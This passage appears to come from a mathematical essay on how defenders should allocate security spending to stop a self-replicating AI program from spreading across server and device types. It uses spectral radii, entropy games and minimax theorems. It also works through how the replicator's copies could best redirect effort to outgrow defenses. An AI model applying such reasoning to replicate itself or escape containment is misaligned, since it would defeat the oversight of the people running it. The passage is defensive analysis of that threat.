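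A defender who does not know m exactly might choose the plan in the third row, which is the best for any m between 0.23 and 0.41. It keeps ρ below 1 until m reaches 0.52, more than twice the limit for the concentrated plan. It also ends small outbreaks much faster than the minimax plan. If m is 0.3, a single escaped copy leads to an average total, counting the original, of 11 copies under this plan and 116 under the minimax plan. But if the copies are fully mobile, ρ rises to 1.2 and the outbreak can keep growing.

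Knowing m would therefore be useful, but no AI test has measured how far a replicator redirects its effort. The proposed experiment with two types of simulated host could provide an estimate of m. If all the free effort goes to the undefended type, the fixed effort cancels out of the redirection score R, and R equals m.

The mobility share could also rise during an outbreak as copies acquire new tools. If m starts at zero and rises by 5 percentage points per generation, an outbreak of 1,000 copies under the concentrated plan would shrink to about 350 in five generations and then start growing. A defender who saw the early decline might conclude that the plan had worked. *Analysis and Control of Epidemics* (2015), a survey of research on networks, describes one-time allocation as a drawback of plans based on eigenvalues, then discusses methods that adjust protection as an epidemic develops.

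### Copies that choose imperfectly

Copies might respond to every difference between targets, but imprecisely, rather than moving some effort perfectly and the rest not at all. Economists call this *quantal response*, where better options get more effort but not all of it. In a common version, the logit rule, the share of effort on type j is proportional to s_j^β, where s_j is the type's residual spread and β measures how sharply copies respond. Copies divide their effort equally among types when β is zero and approach the best response as β grows.

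The same rule describes a copy that values high yields but also values keeping its effort spread out. Akian, Gaubert and colleagues (2019), in *The Operator Approach to Entropy Games*, use the standard formula behind this equivalence:

ln(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_n)) = max over x of Σ x_j (z_j − ln x_j)

The terms −x_j ln x_j add up to the entropy of the effort split, which is largest when effort is even. The full objective is largest when each x_j is proportional to e^(z_j), and setting z_j = β ln s_j gives the logit rule.

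This kind of noise does not change the best plan in the three-type example. Defense is equally effective on every type, so any way of spending the two units leaves the same geometric mean of residual spreads, 0.99. Under the logit rule, ρ is at least the ordinary average of the residual spreads, which is never below their geometric mean, so no plan can push ρ below 0.99. The minimax plan achieves 0.99 for every β. Putting both units on type 1 gives a ρ of 1.20 if β is 0 and 1.55 if β is 1.

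The best plan changes if copies adjust their previous split of effort instead of starting from an even one. Suppose the share of effort on type j is proportional to its old share multiplied by s_j^β. With β = 1, halving a type's residual spread halves the effort it receives relative to the others. Putting all the defense on type 1 then gives a ρ of 1.17, compared with 0.99 for the minimax plan. The best plan is almost exactly the compromise plan from the table, with 1.49 units on type 1 and 0.51 on type 2, and it lowers ρ to 0.84. It keeps ρ below 1 until β reaches about 3.3, while the concentrated plan does so only until β reaches about 0.7.

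Noise cannot raise ρ above its value under the replicator's best response, so a plan that contains a replicator that always plays its best response also contains a noisy one. But the right plan for a noisy replicator can depend on whether it starts from an even split of effort or from its past allocation.

### Improving one row at a time

When yields depend on the parent, the replicator has to consider where its copies can go next. Let b_ij be the yield after defense, x⁰_ij the old effort split and w_i the long-run value of a copy on type i. If each type can reach every other, the best the replicator can do with a mobility share of m satisfies

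ρ w_i = (1 − m) Σ_j x⁰_ij b_ij w_j + m · max_j b_ij w_j for every type i

With m = 0 this is the ordinary eigenvalue equation, and with m = 1 it is the equation for the best loop. For m between 0 and 1, ρ is not a cycle mean, because the effort that cannot shift keeps sending copies off the best loop.

The GPU-and-device example shows how the replicator could solve the equation. Suppose copies used to divide their effort equally, which gave a ρ of 0.95, and can now move half of it. They first put all the free effort into servers. ρ is then 0.99, and a copy on a device is worth 0.39 times as much as one on a server. A server copy's offspring are worth 0.99 server copies under this plan, but would be worth 1.37 if its free effort went to devices. Switching the free effort of server copies to devices raises ρ to 1.18. Device copies already do best by attacking servers, so no further change helps.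 In this example, a mobility share of 11 percent is enough to raise ρ above 1.

Because the rows are independent, the replicator can judge each one separately once it knows w. Redirecting one row to a better target doesn't change the others, so ρ must rise if every type can reach every other. Without row independence, improving one row could force a worse choice in another, and ρ could fall.

Protasov's *spectral simplex method* changes one row per round. *Policy iteration*, like the greedy method described earlier, improves every row before recalculating w. Akian and colleagues compared the two on random problems with between 10 and 500 states, averaging over 30 runs. As the number of states grew, policy iteration became 10 to 100 times as fast as the spectral simplex method. As the number of options per state grew, both methods slowed at about the same rate. A version of the spectral simplex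 method that always changed the row with the most to gain beat the original but not policy iteration. Each round requires a slow eigenvector calculation, so improving many rows at once saves a lot of computation.

*Stabilising the Metzler matrices with applications to dynamical systems* (2019) reports that the greedy method also converges quadratically near the solution, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each round. This suggests that computation would not be much of an obstacle for a replicator that knew the yields.

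The defender can plan against all these responses with one inequality for each host type and each target of its free effort:

(1 − m) Σ_j x⁰_ij b_ij w_j + m · b_it w_t ≤ λ w_i for every type i and target t

Here b_ij = a_ij · exp(−k_j d_j), and the defender chooses the spending d_j and the values w_i to minimize λ. This is again a geometric program of the kind that Preciado and colleagues solve in polynomial time. For 20 host types, it has 400 such inequalities instead of 20. The mobility share can also differ between types, for example if copies on servers have more tools than copies on devices.

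In the GPU-and-device example, when the replicator can shift half its effort, stopping growth takes 0.30 units of defense on servers or 0.36 on devices. Against a fully mobile replicator, it takes 0.69 units on either. Defending servers takes less in the half-mobile case because the fixed effort includes copying from one server to another, which defending devices does not reduce.

### Entropy games

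In these calculations, one side searches for its best plan while the other side's plan stays fixed. Asarin, Cervelle and colleagues (2015), in *Entropy Games and Matrix Multiplication Games*, introduced a game in which both sides choose repeatedly. "Despot" tries to minimize the growth in the number of possible histories, and "Tribune" tries to maximize it. A third participant, "People", has no goal and follows every branch that the other two leave open. If the branches are copies of a program, Despot is the defender and Tribune is the replicator. Asarin and colleagues describe a similar interpretation using populations and mention the spread of computer viruses as an application that nobody had yet explored.

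The version that Akian and colleagues study has a simple recursion. Let V_i(t) be the number of copies that one copy on type i leads to after t generations if both sides play as well as possible. Then V_i(0) = 1, and

V_i(t) = min over defenses at i, max over attacks from i, of Σ_j m_j V_j(t − 1)

where m_j is the number of new copies on type j under the chosen defense and attack. The long-run growth rate is the limit of V_i(t)^(1/t).

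Suppose that servers and devices in the GPU example have separate security teams. Each team can halve the spread from its own machines either to servers or to devices, but not both. For a copy that starts on a server, the recursion gives

2, 1, 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51, …

so the number of copies eventually falls by 20 percent per generation. In the long run, the server team should always halve the spread to devices, and the device team should always halve the spread to servers. With exactly two generations left, however, the server team does better to halve the spread to other servers. A plan that minimizes copies over a short period can therefore differ from one that minimizes long-run growth.

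Asarin and colleagues prove that each side has a best long-run strategy that always makes the same choice for the same type. So if the replicator plays its best strategy, a defender in this game gains nothing in the long run by reacting to the history of the outbreak.

### How hard these games are to solve

When only the replicator has choices, a computer can solve the game in polynomial time. Asarin and colleagues test whether growth stays below a given rate by solving a set of linear inequalities, one for each available row. Akian and colleagues extend the result to games in which the defender has a choice on only a fixed number of types. Their method tries every combination of the defender's choices and solves the replicator's problem for each. Fixing the number of types on which the replicator has a choice does not similarly guarantee a polynomial-time solution.

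With many choices on both sides, an answer is easy to check but may be hard to find. A defense plan can serve as proof that growth stays below a given rate, and an attack plan can serve as proof that it does not. Such problems belong to the class NP ∩ coNP. In *Universal Complexity Bounds Based on Value Iteration and Application to Entropy Games*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2022) say it is an open problem whether the general case has a polynomial-time method. They find one for the original form of the game when its matrices have a fixed rank, which limits how many independent patterns their rows can contain.

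Policy iteration also works when both sides have choices. The computer fixes the defender's plan, finds the replicator's best response, improves the defender's plan and repeats. The running time can grow exponentially in the worst case, although Allamigeon and colleagues say the method is fast on typical problems. In experiments by Akian and colleagues, policy iteration was faster than repeatedly applying a damped form of the recursion when each state had many options, but slower when there were many states. A defender with a few dozen host types could probably use either method.

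The problem becomes much harder without row independence. Suppose two players take turns multiplying by matrices from their own lists, one trying to slow the growth of the product and the other trying to speed it up. Asarin and colleagues prove that, even if no matrix has a negative entry, no algorithm can always tell whether the player trying to speed up growth can force the product to grow at least twofold per round.

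*Continuity and approximability of competitive spectral radii* (Akian, Gaubert and colleagues, 2025) shows that if every entry is positive, the value can be approximated and small errors in the entries cause only small errors in the value. But the paper's bound on computing time rises steeply with the number of dimensions. With ten host types, halving the permitted error would multiply the bound by about a million.

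If a replicator's rows are tied, for example because it must give every copy the same order, the defender can avoid this calculation by treating the rows as independent. This adds options that the replicator does not have, so the result can overstate its growth rate but never understate it. The defender might therefore spend more than necessary.

### Kozyakin's minimax theorem

The matrix K separates into a part that the replicator chooses and a part that the defender chooses. Let X be the matrix with entries x_ij a_ij, and let D be a matrix with exp(−k_j d_j) in the j-th place on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then K = XD. Kozyakin (2016), in *Minimax theorem for the spectral radius of the product of non-negative matrices*, proves that if A and B come from closed and bounded sets of non-negative matrices, each with independent rows, then

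min over A of max over B of ρ(AB) = max over B of min over A of ρ(AB)

If D takes the role of A and X the role of B, the growth rate is therefore the same whether the defender or the replicator commits first. The usual proofs of such theorems require the payoff to be convex in one side's choice and concave in the other's. Kozyakin could not find such a property for ρ(AB), so he used row independence instead. If some matrix in a row-independent set would improve one entry of the product with a vector, the set contains a matrix that improves that entry without worsening any other.

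Two small matrices show why the condition matters. Each side must choose one of

[[1, 0], [0, 0]] or [[0, 0], [0, 1]]

If the defender chooses first, the replicator picks the same matrix, and ρ of the product is 1. If the replicator chooses first, the defender picks the other matrix, and ρ is 0. The first matrix keeps only type 1 open and the second keeps only type 2 open, so the defender can't close both. If the defender could choose each row independently, it could close both types, and ρ would be 0 in either order.

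### What a shared budget changes

A shared defense budget also ties rows together. Each row of D contains the defense on one host type, and money spent on one type is not available for another. The set of possible D matrices therefore lacks row independence, and Kozyakin's theorem does not directly cover the main problem. It does cover several related ones:

- Each host type has its own team and its own budget.
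- The defender chooses the strength of one shared measure that cuts every yield, because Kozyakin extends the theorem to lists of matrices in which each is larger than the last in every entry.
- Separate budgets and a shared measure operate together, because the extension also covers products of such sets.

When each type has its own team, the defender can also improve one row at a time. According to *Maximal acyclic subgraphs and closest stable matrices* (2019), the matrix has the smallest possible ρ exactly when, for some leading eigenvector w, no other available row i would reduce the value of the offspring of a copy on type i.

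A shared budget that the defender can divide freely needs a different argument, which the following derivation supplies. It uses a known formula for ρ, which Akian and colleagues attribute to Donsker and Varadhan. Let f_ij again be the share of a line's steps that go from type i to type j, and let F_i be the total flow through type i. Then

ln ρ = max over f of [Σ f_ij (ln a_ij − k_j d_j) + Σ f_ij ln(x_ij F_i / f_ij)]

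For any given flow and effort split, the expression in brackets is linear in the defender's spending. It is concave in the replicator's choices if we describe them by the flows f_ij and the products x_ij F_i. The standard minimax theorem for convex-concave functions therefore applies, so it makes no difference who moves first, whatever the mobility share. When all effort is free, the best split is x_ij = f_ij / F_i. The second sum is then zero, and the remaining terms lead to the linear program for dependent host types.

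The three-type example confirms this. If m is 0.3 and the replicator must commit first, it can put about 70 percent of its free effort into type 2 and 30 percent into type 3. The defender's best reply still leaves ρ at 0.91, the same value as in the table for a defender who commits first.

This argument uses the exponential form of defense, which makes the logarithm of each yield linear in spending. It would also work for other measures with diminishing returns, as long as the logarithm of the remaining spread is a convex function of spending. A measure that does nothing until the defender has paid for all of it does not meet this condition.

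### When defenses are all or nothing

Suppose there are three host types, and a copy on any of them can make 1.5 copies on either of the others but none on its own type. The defender can disconnect exactly one type. If the defender moves first, copies on each remaining type replicate onto the other, and their number grows by 50 percent per generation. If the replicator moves first, its best plan is to divide every copy's effort equally between the other two types. The defender then disconnects any one type, and each remaining copy makes only 0.75 new copies. Disconnecting one type therefore gives a growth rate of 1.5 or 0.75, depending on who moves first.

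In this example, a defender who could disconnect machines quickly after seeing where copies were going would benefit from waiting, but only if the replicator could not adjust its effort afterward. Otherwise, the relevant growth rate is 1.5.

Choosing what to disconnect is also computationally hard. Delmas and colleagues noted that minimizing ρ by removing a given number of nodes is NP-complete when the pattern of spread is fixed. The problem remains hard against a fully mobile replicator. If every possible link between different types has a yield of 1.5, for example, growth stops only if the types left connected contain no loop. Finding the smallest set of types whose removal breaks every loop is the *feedback vertex set* problem, and deciding whether a set of a given size exists was one of the first problems proved NP-complete. Choosing individual links to cut is a similar problem and is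 also NP-complete.

This matters less for a short list of host types than for a network of individual machines. With 20 types, there are about a million choices of what to disconnect, and Karp's method can quickly find the best remaining loop for each. With 100 types, there are about 10^30 choices. Grouping similar machines into types makes the problem easier, but it can hide a small group of machines that connects two otherwise separate parts of the network.

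Recent advances in algorithms do not remove the obstacle. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes faster algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October 2026 for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The algorithms would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. But it is still unknown whether every NP problem can be solved in polynomial time.

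Defenders can still find usable plans for many large cases. They can add a yes-or-no variable for each host type to the linear program, which turns it into an *integer program*. Software for these programs searches for good plans while calculating a lower bound on the growth rate any plan could achieve. Eurasia Review recommends reporting that bound along with the plan. For example, if the best plan found gives a growth rate of 0.95 and the bound is 0.93, more searching could lower the rate by at most 0.02. If the plan gives 1.1 and the bound is 0.7, the defender still does not know whether the budget is large enough.

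Partial protection can also produce plans that fund only a few types, without this difficulty. Like the exponential model, *Multi-Stage Sparse Resource Allocation for Control of Spreading Processes over Networks* (2021) uses logarithmic costs, which favor plans that fund few targets while keeping the problem convex. In the three-type example, the best plan funds only one type when m is zero and two when m is 0.3.
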